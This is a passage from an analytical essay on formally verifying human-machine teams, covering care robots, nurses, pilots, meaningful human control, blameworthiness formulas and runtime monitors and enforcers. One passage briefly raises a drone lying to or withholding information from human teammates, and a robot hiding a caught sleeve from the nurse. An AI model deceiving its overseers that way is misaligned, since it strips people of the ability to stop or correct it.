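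The pilot has the final say, but she can be wrong. If she wrongly rejects the warning, the aircraft continues to use an incorrect position, even though the team still has the properties that the researchers proved.

The researchers next checked that the copilot's program met its contract. They translated the program for a model checker and also ran it in a flight simulator. Over the whole process they found nine errors: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the pilot's. Two of the design errors would have undermined the pilot's authority, because the program had no rule for her agreeing or disagreeing with a warning, or for her choice after an aborted landing. Another design error was that the copilot didn't check whether a sensor was reliable before switching to it.

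The link between the two proofs is weak, however. The researchers developed the contract and the program in parallel, and the contract depends on a "recommended sensor" that the program doesn't have, so they checked the closest equivalent formulas they could write. One is meant to ensure that the copilot doesn't switch sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. As printed, it uses the standard "until", so it also requires the pilot to agree eventually. The formula passed, so the model it was checked on can't have included a flight in which the pilot keeps refusing.

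### Who is to blame when the nurse is late?

Suppose the nurse answers after six minutes and the resident is badly hurt. The robot met its contract and the proof is correct, so under the contracts only the nurse failed. The main ethical objection to contracts for people is that they can turn a design problem into somebody's personal failure.

The nurse's contract may have been impossible to keep. If she looks after twelve flats and a call takes ten minutes, she cannot respond within two minutes to a fall that happens just after another call begins. An engineer who proves the property for each flat separately will not notice this conflict, because each proof assumes the nurse is free. The company also has a reason to make strong assumptions about her, since they make the robot's guarantee easier to prove.

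In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett explains that under US rules the pilot in command is responsible for the flight, however much of it is automated. The pilot can delegate authority, but not responsibility, to a machine and can take that authority back. Pritchett criticizes designers for letting the automation act on its own and expecting people to notice subtle problems and take over instantly, often in situations they rarely practise.

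A defender of contracts could reply that writing an assumption down at least lets people object to it. The nurse can read "answers every alert within two minutes" and tell her manager that this won't work with twelve flats, and engineers can then address the problem.

Engineers can weaken the guarantee so that it depends less on the human. If the robot calls a second nurse whenever the first hasn't answered by minute 3, the guarantee that someone else has been called doesn't depend on the first nurse. This guarantee is weaker because the second nurse might not answer either. Engineers can also build an assumption about the human into the controls. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest greying out the "abort landing" option when the aircraft isn't landing, so that the pilot can't choose it at the wrong time. This makes the assumption true, but it also means that software controls when the pilot,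 who has the final say, can exercise it.

Another possibility is to measure whether people do what the proof requires. This takes a lot of data. Even if the nurse answers in time in all of 100 trials, her real failure rate could be as high as 3%. The trials should also include night shifts and several falls at once, or they will only show that she answers in time when nothing else is happening.

Software can also monitor the assumption during use and report when the nurse starts to take longer than two minutes. Researchers have developed runtime checks for robot-assisted dressing, and the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (2026) considers automation that adjusts to the pilot's state. But an employer could use a log of every late answer to blame the nurse. The same log could show that she has too many flats, so it matters who sees it and what they may use it for.

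These are good reasons to state assumptions about people, and they answer much of the objection when engineers follow up on those assumptions. They don't determine who is to blame for a particular late answer, because that requires a definition of blame as well as a broken contract.

### People change when the machine is on

The machine itself can also change how people behave, making earlier measurements outdated. A familiar example is a driver who looks at the road less once the car steers itself. Pritchett says that "human operators are poor monitors" and traces the point to a 1951 National Research Council report. The Army laboratory's review warns that pilots may misuse automation, rely on it too much or not use it when they should. Both sources support the general concern, but neither gives a number that an engineer could put into a model of a nurse.

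Short experiments are unlikely to show how people's behavior changes as they work with a robot over a long period. The handover study found no significant change over each volunteer's ten attempts. But the volunteers had just been trained and were told to try to succeed, so their situation was very different from that of a factory worker taking her thousandth table leg from the same robot.

The effect on a guarantee could be large. Suppose the nurse's figures of 92% and 6% come from her first month with the robot, and that after a year of mostly false alarms she answers only 80% of alerts and silences 15%. The probability that she answers in time falls from 97.5% to 92%, so failures more than triple even though the robot and the proof are unchanged.

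A better human model would include this change. For example, it could represent the nurse as attentive or inattentive, with each false alarm making her more likely to become inattentive. A checker might then show that a more sensitive fall detector leads to fewer answered falls, because it also produces more false alarms. The engineer would need data from months of use to set these probabilities. If the robot also adapts to the nurse, as in the adaptive systems that the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory recommends, the engineer might have to collect the data again after each change to how the robot adapts.

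Models of human teammates also tend to leave out how people make a team safer. The nurse may hear the resident's slurred speech and send help, even though the robot has detected no fall and has no rule for a stroke. If a model contains only the nurse's mistakes, removing her from the team will always appear to make the resident safer. The NASA report *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) calls for research into how well people in human–machine teams can deal with unforeseen dangers.

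## Can human control and responsibility be checked?

A nurse can answer every alert in time and still have no real control over the robot, for example if all she can do is press "accept" before the picture has loaded. She lacks meaningful human control, a term that comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Engineers can express part of this idea as properties of a model, but the rest concerns what somebody understands, and they have to examine people to check that.

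### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being "in the loop" is not enough to give a person control. The person may be able to influence some parts of the process but not the morally relevant ones, or may know too little to do more than push a button when a light goes on.

They start from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who cannot go outside to help someone in the street fails to respond to a reason that he recognises. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but the process isn't his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these ideas into two conditions for machines:

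- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved, and would act differently if those reasons or the facts were different.
- Tracing: at least one person understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it.

Tracking is mostly about how the system behaves. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts it with control in classic engineering, which depends on how well the controller can operate the machine. A robot can satisfy the tracking condition without anyone steering it, and can fail it even when a nurse is at the joystick.

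An engineer could check tracking, like privacy, by comparing runs that differ in only one respect. For privacy, the warehouse screen must stay the same when only a packer's heart rate changes, but for tracking, a surveillance drone must change its behaviour when the only difference is that there are children below.

Someone still has to list the relevant reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, adds that these reasons may not favour a single action. If the resident has bumped her knee and wants to be left alone, the robot could respect that or call the nurse, and either choice may be defensible. A checker then has no single correct action to compare with the robot's. The engineer could still require the robot to pick an acceptable option or let a person choose.

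The tracing condition concerns a person's understanding. Kozlovski discusses the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a test driver present. Declaring the driver responsible would not have satisfied the condition. The responsible person needs suitable training, and the system must allow them to act. An engineer can check whether the controls work in time, but a training certificate is only a proxy for understanding.

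### Who decides about the civilians?

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter rule. Humans must make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values, although a machine may carry out a decision that a human made earlier. A drone that has learned to climb when it sees civilians, to protect their privacy, could satisfy the tracking condition but would break this rule unless a person had made that decision for it.

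Van Diggelen and colleagues describe reusable "team design patterns" to help designers divide the work. The table applies four of them to the drone. The last two columns go beyond their paper.

| Pattern | Example | An engineer can check that | It still depends on whether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human watches and takes over | the operator takes control when civilians appear | the handover works quickly enough | the operator notices them |
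| Human decides in advance | the operator forbids low flight over civilians before take-off | the drone obeys | the operator foresaw the situation |
| Human decides in advance and again at the time | the operator can also change the order during the flight | the latest order takes effect | the operator has time to reconsider |
| Machine recognises the moral issue, human decides | the drone reports civilians and waits for an answer | every detection leads to a report | the drone detects them and the operator understands the report |

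Deciding in advance gives people more time to think but less information about the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving room for late changes. They acknowledge that the patterns do not guarantee meaningful control.

They also invited eight soldiers to walk through a simulated mission with a dog-shaped robot, using virtual reality and a treadmill. Some soldiers considered control important but did not want to approve many of the robot's activities, because doing so would add to their workload. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing.

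Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest three measures of human control: whether people feel in control, whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later judge the team's decisions to have been ethically appropriate. The first is weak on its own, since a person might feel in control while pressing a button that isn't connected to anything.

### A stop button in strategic logic

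Strategic logic adds to temporal logic a way to describe what people and machines can bring about. ⟨⟨nurse⟩⟩ φ means that the nurse has a strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. A strategy is a plan that specifies an action for every situation. A simple control property is:

G ⟨⟨nurse⟩⟩ F[0,k] stopped

At every moment, the nurse has at least one plan that will stop the robot within k seconds, whatever the robot does.

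Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot pulls the resident up from her chair. In some lifts, the gripper catches her sleeve and injures her after five seconds unless someone stops the robot. The stop button takes up to two seconds to work, so the control property holds with k = 2. But the nurse also needs to let the safe lifts finish, or the resident will never get out of her chair.

| What the nurse can see | Can she stop the robot within 2 seconds? | Can she stop every bad lift in time and let the good ones finish? |
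|---|---|---|
| the caught sleeve, at once | yes | yes: the arm stops by second 2 |
| the same picture in good and bad lifts | yes | no |
| the caught sleeve, but she needs 4 seconds to recognise it | yes | no: the arm may stop as late as second 6 |
| the same, but a slower arm takes 10 seconds to injure her | yes | yes: the arm stops by second 6 |

If the nurse can't tell whether the gripper has caught the sleeve, a checker that ignores this will still find a strategy she can't follow, which is to press "stop" when the sleeve is caught. Engineers can rule out such strategies by requiring the same action in all situations that look the same to her. She can then stop every lift or none of them, and neither is acceptable. A sensor in the gripper that turns on a warning light when the sleeve is caught would give her a strategy she can use.

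The control property measures time from the moment the nurse acts, so it does not account for the four seconds she needs beforehand. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that unexpectedly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. They cite the term "moral crumple zone" for such cases, in which a person takes the blame for a design fault. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* makes a similar objection to simply putting an operator in a weapon's "kill chain", since the operator often has little information and little time.

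Strategic logic also offers a definition of responsibility, under which someone is responsible for an outcome if they had a strategy to prevent it. Even the nurse with the ambiguous picture is then responsible for the injury, because she could have stopped every lift. That seems too harsh, since the resident would never have got up. The definition could require that the strategy also let the good lifts finish. The nurse is then still responsible if the definition ignores what people can see, but not if it counts only strategies she could follow given what she can see. The designer is responsible under either version, provided that he could have known about the problem, because he could have fitted a sensor that stops the arm when the gripper catches a sleeve.

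### A team with eleven members

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (Abeywickrama et al., 2023) models teams of people and drones that search a disaster area. It uses MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, to check the agents' decisions against formulas for safety, controllability and ethical concerns. The larger model has two teams with 11 agents in total.

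They concentrate on dilemmas, in which no option is clearly better than the others. In one example, a drone above a football stadium is about to run out of battery. It can crash into the crowd or climb above 500 feet and hit a small passenger aircraft. Other dilemmas concern control, such as whether a drone may lie to its human teammates or withhold information from them. This also matters for the nurse's stop button, because a robot that hides from her that the sleeve is caught takes away her strategy without disabling the button.

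Abeywickrama and colleagues use counterexamples and step-by-step simulation to show why the model allows or blocks an action. These explanations are for the engineer who builds the system. A rescuer would need something much shorter, and a successful check does not show that she understands the drone. The researchers describe their method as a step towards evidence for certification, which seems fair.

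### How much difference could the nurse have made?

Having a strategy is a matter of yes or no. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. It compares what a person did, a, with something else they could have done, a′:

blameworthiness = (P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′)) × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

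If the alternative would not have lowered the probability of harm, the result is 0. If the alternative would have had a lower cost, its extra cost counts as 0. Costs include effort, time and danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger N is, the less an extra cost reduces the result. The person's overall degree is the highest result for any alternative.

If the nurse dismisses an alert without looking, the probability that the resident comes to harm is 0.30, compared with 0.10 if she checks the camera. Checking has an extra cost of 2, and N is 10, so her degree of blameworthiness for dismissing the alert is (0.30 − 0.10) × 8/10 = 0.16.

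She could also have sent a neighbour round, which would have lowered the probability to 0.05 at a cost of 5. That gives 0.25 × 5/10 = 0.125. The camera check gives the higher result, so her degree stays at 0.16. If her only alternative had been to check the camera while another resident was choking, at a cost of 9, her degree would have been 0.02.

The choice of N is partly subjective, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge, and so is the choice of probabilities. After a month of false alarms, the nurse may believe that dismissing an alert raises the risk by only 0.01. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the calculation to use what a person ought to have believed, as in the case of a doctor who harms a patient because he was too lazy to read a drug's warnings. The nurse's belief is more reasonable than the doctor's because it came from experience with the alarm.

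Her degree of blameworthiness depends only on what one could expect beforehand, so it is the same whether or not the resident is hurt. An engineer can therefore calculate it while designing the system and look for points where one person's small slip would make a large difference.

### The designer's share depends on the question

The same formula applies to the designer. Suppose he chose an alert that only beeps, and nurses dismiss half of them. If the alert also showed a picture, they would dismiss one in ten. The probability of harm per alert is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20 with the beep alone, and 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.12 with the picture added. The difference is 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the nurse, so the designer seems much less to blame even before any discount for cost.

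But his choice affects every alert. The next table assumes 1,000 independent alerts a year and ignores cost.

| Outcome | Probability with the beep | Probability with the picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| this alert ends in harm | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| at least one alert this year ends in harm | almost 1 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| more than 150 alerts this year end in harm | almost 1 | about 0.002 | almost 1 |

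The designer made one decision, but his degree of blameworthiness can be almost anything from 0 to 1, depending on the outcome in question. Anyone who publishes such a number should therefore state the outcome, the alternatives, the costs and the source of the probabilities.

### When each person expects the other to do nothing

Suppose the robot alerts both the nurse and the resident's daughter. The nurse can see what is wrong, and the daughter has the key. The probability of harm falls from 0.30 to 0.10 only if both respond. Each correctly expects the other to ignore the alert, so neither could have made a difference alone. Each therefore has a degree of 0, although together they could have helped.

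Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem with fishermen who all overfish because they expect the others to. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) addresses it by first calculating a degree of blame for the whole group. The degree depends on how far the members could have lowered the probability of harm by coordinating, discounted by the cost of coordinating. If the fishermen have no common language, that cost is very high, and the group has little blame.

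Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame using the Shapley value from game theory. Each member's share is the amount they would add to the group's blame by joining it, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. This is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, they don't depend on the members' names, and a person who adds more to every possible group never gets a smaller share.

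If coordinating takes no effort, the nurse and the daughter have a group degree of 0.20 and a share of 0.10 each. The example can also include the designer, who could have fitted a lock that the robot can open for paramedics. Suppose this would have lowered the probability to 0.10, whether or not the other two helped.

| Group considered | Nurse | Daughter | Designer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
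| nurse and daughter | 0.100 | 0.100 | not included | 0.20 |
| all three | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.133 | 0.20 |

In four of the six possible orders, the designer joins before the nurse and daughter have both joined, and adds the full 0.20. The nurse adds 0.20 in only one order, after the daughter and before the designer. A company that calculates shares only for the people who received the alert would therefore triple the nurse's share.

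The cost of acting also affects the shares. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill. One member who voted no has a degree of 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units, and 0.120 if it would have cost 500. The group's degree is 0.390 in both cases.

### Is responsibility a number?

Many people would object that moral responsibility is not a quantity. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and can't be divided among them. If he is right, the shares need not add up to the group's total, and the Shapley value loses its justification.

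"Responsible" also has several meanings. Kozlovski distinguishes accountability (whether someone deserves blame or sanctions), answerability (whether they can explain the action) and attributability (whether the action reflects who they are and what they value). The nurse with a degree of 0.16 may still owe the family a full explanation, and so may the designer, because answerability is not divided in proportion to the degree.

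The formula also gives strange results when there is a backup. Suppose a nurse silences an alert because she wants the resident to suffer, but a second nurse is certain to respond just as quickly. The first nurse's action doesn't change the probability of harm, so her degree is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for a man who poisons someone when another person was certain to make him kill the victim anyway. They add that such certainty is unrealistic, and they define intention separately, so the man can still count as having intended to kill.

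A defender of the formula can reply that it determines only who could have prevented what, and at what cost. Friedenberg and Halpern call blameworthiness "not the whole story" of moral responsibility and note that courts use other considerations. Under joint and several liability, for example, an injured person can recover all the damages from any one liable party, however small that party's share of the blame.

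This reply works well when engineers are comparing designs. It is useful for them to know that a warning light would let the nurse prevent an injury that only the designer can prevent now, whatever they think about blame. The reply is less convincing after an accident, when a manager who reads "nurse: 0.16, designer: 0.08" is likely to treat the numbers as a verdict. Reporting the probabilities and costs without combining them would give the manager the same information and leave the judgement to people.

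### Handling a machine like a dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes a different way to make responsibility clear. He argues that people who work with opaque autonomous systems in fields such as medicine and war should see themselves as "handlers", like soldiers who work with combat dogs. The handler doesn't know exactly why the dog acts as it does, but has trained with it long enough to sense when it is likely to misbehave. The handler decides when to let the dog off the leash and is responsible for what it does.

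Wood therefore considers familiarity more important than transparency. He wants handlers to help train the system, try to trick or break it, and help investigate what went wrong after a mission. This would give them much of the understanding that the tracing condition requires. He also expects handlers to refuse to use the system when doing so would be too dangerous.

He acknowledges that machines differ from dogs in several ways. Networked machines can spread one mistake across many platforms. People can also become too attached to a machine that is supposed to be expendable. He cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

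The weakest part of the proposal is the step from being a handler to being responsible. A handler who recognises danger but can't stop the machine in time is in the same position as the nurse who needs four seconds to notice the caught sleeve, and making her the handler doesn't give her a strategy. The analogy also suits a soldier with one robot better than a nurse who supervises twelve flats and had no part in training the robots. Her role as handler could become another moral crumple zone.

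Wood's claim about familiarity can be tested, because he expects handlers to predict reliably which situations will lead to mistakes. An employer could show the nurse 100 recorded situations, half of which led to errors, and ask her to predict the robot's behaviour in each before she sees it. If she does no better than someone who has never worked with the robot, she lacks the familiarity that Wood's argument requires. A good result would be evidence that she understands the robot, but only that version of it, so she would have to retake the test after a software update.

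## What can be guaranteed once the team is deployed and working?

A software update can invalidate a proof about a robot, and it can also leave a nurse unfamiliar with how the robot behaves. Engineers prove properties of a model, but residents live with an installed robot whose code, settings and surroundings keep changing. Engineers can partly make up for this by checking the robot while it runs, although these checks work much better for rules that forbid an action than for rules that require one.

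### From the model to the flat

Even if software translates the repaired camera design into code without mistakes, the code's decisions depend on inputs such as "the resident said no", which engineers have to connect to a microphone. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open problem, because engineers must link every abstract term in a rule to what the robot's sensors and motors do.

Many of these links are thresholds. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a rehabilitation robot whose rules treat a room as "too warm" at 26 °C or above. The rule doesn't help a patient who feels faint at 25 °C, and checking the rules for conflicts won't reveal this problem, because the check gives the same result whatever the threshold is.

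Time in the model also has to be linked to real time. In one requirement for their dressing robot, Chakraborty and colleagues defined "timely" as five "ticks" of the model's clock, not as a number of seconds. Five ticks last half a second on a robot that runs ten steps a second, but five seconds on one that runs one step a second. Consent changes much more slowly. Calinescu and colleagues point out that people may need to renew it only after days or weeks, while a robot senses and decides in fractions of a second. Somebody has to decide when earlier consent expires, and the camera model has no step for that decision.

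The next table shows how some changes after installation would affect the guarantee that the camera never records without consent.

| Change | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer changes how the robot handles calls | The proof concerned the old design, so an engineer must run the checker again |
| An update delays the camera's shutdown by half a second | The proof assumes an instant stop, so it no longer applies to this robot |
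| The installer makes the microphone less sensitive | The camera still obeys the consent flag, but the flag may miss a quiet "no" |
| The family adds a second camera | The model has only one camera, so nobody has proved anything about the other |
| The daughter may now consent for her mother | The property still holds, but "consent" means something else |
| The nurse works different hours | None, because the model lets her call at any moment |

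An engineer who reran the old model after every software update would miss all of these problems. To find them, she would have to update the model first and also check the flat.

Trials with people can reveal some of what a model leaves out. According to *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025), the hazard analysis for a dressing robot relied on simplified scenarios, so the researchers watched people dress other people and refined the requirements. An installer could run a similar, smaller trial by asking the resident to say "no" from each room.

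### What a monitor can decide

A monitor can check only what has happened so far, so it can detect that a camera has recorded without consent, but not that a robot will never answer a question.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a program which enforces rules by watching another program and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. These forbid something that can be recognised from a finite part of a run. In Basin's (2012) summary of the result, the sequence of the system's actions must also be enough to tell whether the system complies. A liveness property promises something "eventually", with no deadline, so no finite run can show that the system has broken it.

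The restriction affects few of the requirements for a care robot. Of the 117 formal requirements for the dressing robot, only seven are open-ended: three say "eventually", and four give no timing, which the software interprets as "eventually". At most ten more are hard to judge because they contain a probability, and a single failure doesn't refute "at least 90% of the time". A monitor could detect violations of the remaining requirements, of which there are at least 100, if it can observe the conditions they mention.

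However, stopping the robot is often the wrong remedy. If the robot must call for help within four minutes of a fall, stopping it only ensures that it misses the deadline, so the enforcer has to make the call itself. Computer scientists call an enforcer that can insert and suppress actions an "edit automaton" and have proved that it can enforce all safety properties and some liveness properties.

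Suppose every picture the robot sends to the nurse must eventually appear in the resident's log. An enforcer can hold each picture back until the log entry is ready and then release both. If the log is broken, the nurse never gets a picture, but the robot has still followed the rule. This method suits data better than movement, since an enforcer can't hold back a push the resident has already felt. The theory also allows the enforcer to wait indefinitely, which is unrealistic when someone is lying on the floor.

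| Property | What a monitor can report | What an enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The camera never records without consent | a violation, as soon as it happens | block the recording |
| The robot calls for help within 4 minutes of a fall | a violation, after 4 minutes | make the call |
| The nurse answers within 2 minutes | a violation, after 2 minutes | alert somebody else |
| The robot eventually answers the resident's question | an answer, but never a violation | give an answer, if it has one |
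| The supervisor's screen doesn't depend on heart rates | no violation, from one run alone | keep heart rates away from the screen |

An enforcer that can insert events can also defeat the purpose of a rule. For example, it could make the camera property true by setting the consent flag to "yes" whenever the camera starts. Engineers therefore have to specify which events the enforcer may create. It may turn the camera off, but only the resident should be able to set the flag to "yes".

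Schneider's result also depends on how engineers install the monitor. According to the slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, the monitor must get control at every relevant event, and nobody may be able to tamper with it. If a maintenance program can start the camera directly, the monitor can't block that recording.

A second sensor can correct some errors in what the monitor observes. In *A ROS Adapter for RTLola* (2025), a monitor on an uncrewed aircraft compares the people that a learned detector has found near the landing site with objects in laser depth images, which reduces false alarms. Finding people the detector missed would require a check that starts from the laser images.

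Engineers can also examine an enforcer before they install it. *Run-time Requirement Enforcement of Safety Requirements of Human-Robot Interactions* (Esper, Wildermann and Teich, 2025) proposes building enforcers as small state machines and calculating the probability that safety requirements hold, and applies the calculation to two human-robot scenarios.

### An enforcer for an exercise session

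De Sanctis and colleagues built an enforcer called SLEEC@run.time. Their robot helps people with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre to follow a strict diet and exercise programme, and the enforcer adds nine SLEEC rules to its ordinary software. The researchers divide the system's possible states into three regions:

- Ethics-respectful: no rule applies at the moment, assuming that the rules are complete.
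- Ethics-critical: a rule applies, and the robot can do what it requires to return to the respectful region.
- Ethics-disregarding: the behaviour is unacceptable and the robot has no way back, because it has no rules, its rules are incomplete or it doesn't fulfil them.

The regions' names are somewhat misleading. One rule requires the robot to deliver a meal when the patient is ready, so an ordinary lunch counts as ethics-critical. A worse problem arises if the robot harms a patient in a way that no rule covers. The robot is then in the ethics-disregarding region, but the enforcer cannot distinguish this from the ethics-respectful region because no rule applies in either.

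The enforcer works in a loop that engineers call MAPE-K, for "monitor, analyse, plan and execute" with shared knowledge:

1. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions, such as "the patient is not exercising".
2. The enforcer runs a model of the rules on these conditions and obtains the robot's obligations.
3. An executor translates the obligations into tasks.
4. The robot's own software carries out the tasks ahead of anything else it had planned, once it can safely change what it is doing.

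The model is an abstract state machine, a mathematical description made of "if this condition, then this update" instructions that a simulator can run directly. Under one rule, when the patient takes a break during an exercise session, the robot shows her the next exercise after a minute's rest, unless she has done too few repetitions, has already been encouraged, or has physical problems from the exercise.

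Let c₀ mean that it is training time and the patient isn't exercising, c₁ that she did too few repetitions, c₂ that the robot has already encouraged her, and c₃ that she has physical problems. The executable rule is:

| Condition | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| c₀ ∧ ¬c₁ | show the next exercise after one minute |
| c₀ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ | encourage her |
| c₀ ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ ¬c₃ | ask her on the screen how she wants to continue |
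| c₀ ∧ c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃ | tell her that the session is suspended, and alert the nurse |

Whenever c₀ is true, exactly one line applies, so the robot gets a clear instruction. But a patient who stops early because her knee hurts gets encouragement before anyone asks about the knee. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot doesn't mistake a lack of motivation for an injury, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software. That reason doesn't apply to a patient who hurts her knee on the last repetition. She has done enough repetitions, so c₁ is false, and the robot shows her the next exercise.

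This follows from Troquard and colleagues' reading of "unless", which De Sanctis and colleagues adopt. Under Calinescu and colleagues' reading, the robot would alert the nurse in both cases.

A rule about meals has the same structure. If the patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds her. If she is asleep, it wakes her gently, and if that fails within five minutes, it alerts the nurse. If she is in REM sleep, it lets her sleep and informs the nurse. The last exception requires the robot to alert the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but in the executable form this exception applies only when she is in REM sleep. If she is awake and at risk, the rule requires only a reminder to eat, and her safety depends on the robot's ordinary software.

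### Four interviews and 750 tests

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics about the rules. All four had published on SLEEC, and they found the rules generally clear and correct. They suggested improvements, including a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. Their background would help them notice a badly constructed rule, but a diabetes nurse might have been quicker to ask about clinical risks such as hypoglycaemia.

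The experts disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data if she hasn't consented or the person asking isn't authorised. The researchers had linked the rule to autonomy. One expert objected that it reflects a legal requirement, while two others thought that it does protect autonomy. The researchers adopted the first expert's view and relabelled the rule, which doesn't change how the robot behaves.

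The researchers tested the enforcer on 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, and the robot's obligations matched the expected ones every time. A test program supplied the conditions directly, so no sensor had to detect pain or a bad mood. The expected obligations came from the meaning of the rules, so the tests could show that the software follows the rules but not that the rules are right.

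The rule for starting a session illustrates the difference. If the patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, the robot should ask whether it may leave the door open. Under the rule as printed, the robot also does nothing if "permission was not asked", so a robot that hasn't asked yet never will. This is probably a mistake in the wording, but a robot with the same mistake in its software would pass a test that checks it against the rule.

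The tests by De Sanctis and colleagues support the claim that the enforcer always picks the obligation the rules require. They do not support the paper's broader conclusion that the enforcer always brings the system back to the ethics-respectful region. Whether a patient resumes exercising after the robot encourages her depends on the patient, and the tests included no patients.

The enforcer was fast, getting an obligation to the robot an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and 104 milliseconds at most. Running the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds on average, so nearly all the delay came from the surrounding software and the network. These times don't include recognising that a patient is in pain or carrying out the response, both of which probably take much longer.

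In 5,500 further tests on 110 artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules each, the time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so twice as many clauses took about four times as long. For a set about the size of Autocar, a published example with 39 rules, the average was only 15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

For the 750 tests, the researchers used a small TurtleBot instead of an assistive robot, partly so that its own perception wouldn't affect the conditions. They separately demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. That prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, so it can't enforce the minute's rest.

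### Recalculating the risk during dressing

A jacket can catch on the resident's elbow while a robot pulls it up her arm. The chance of this depends on her and the jacket, so engineers can't determine it in advance. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) proposes updating such probabilities while the robot works.

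The model has ten stages, including dressing, a possible snag, a request for human help, an attempt by the robot to free the garment, and an aborted task. A model checker first derives formulas for the risks, leaving the probabilities as unknowns. During dressing, the robot estimates the probabilities from its sensors and the user's responses and inserts them into the formulas, so it doesn't have to run the model checker again. Two of the requirements are that the probability of aborting the task is at most 10% and that the robot finishes dressing the user in at least 90% of cases.

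The updated estimate of a probability is:

p = (c × p₀ + k × m) / (c + k)

Here p₀ is the original estimate, c is its weight, k is the number of observations, and m is their average, with recent ones counting more. Suppose the original estimated probability of a snag is 10%, c is 10, and after ten observations m is 40%. The new estimate is (10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.4) / 20 = 25%. If a calculated risk then exceeds its limit, the robot either slows down and uses less force, or stops.

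Once the team is deployed, the only guarantee is that the robot responds to its estimate of the risk. The actual risk may differ from that estimate, especially when the robot has observed a new user only a few times.

The formulas also have to be right, and one of the published ones seems to be wrong. It gives the probability that a snag gets worse undetected:

P = (100 × p₃ × p₂ + 98 × p₂ − 99) / (88 × p₂ − 100)

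The robot notices a possible snag with probability p₂ and keeps watching without doing anything about it with probability p₃. More inaction should mean more risk, as Rafiq and colleagues say themselves. But with p₂ = 0.5, the formula gives the opposite:

| Probability of inaction (p₃) | Calculated risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 0% |

With p₂ = 0.9 and p₃ = 0.5, the result is −164%. Rafiq and colleagues limit results to between 0 and 1, so the risk would be set to zero. Their chart is described as showing that risk rises with inaction, so the mistake may be only in the printed formula. But a robot that used that formula would become less cautious as the danger grew, and updating the probabilities wouldn't correct the mistake.

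The thresholds for this failure are also inconsistent. On one chart, a probability below 50% counts as safe. Another chart multiplies the probability by a cost of 10 and raises an alert when the result reaches 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 3%. A 20% probability is therefore safe on the first chart but raises an alert on the second.

Rafiq and colleagues evaluated this part of the system by calculation, without testing it on a robot. They found that reliable human help can compensate for a robot that is bad at freeing garments, and that a robot that is good at it can compensate for unreliable help. The calculated probabilities depend on the controller that moves the arm and responds to excessive force or complaints of pain. That controller went through physical dressing trials, but the researchers did not formally verify it.

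### Changing the rules while the robot works

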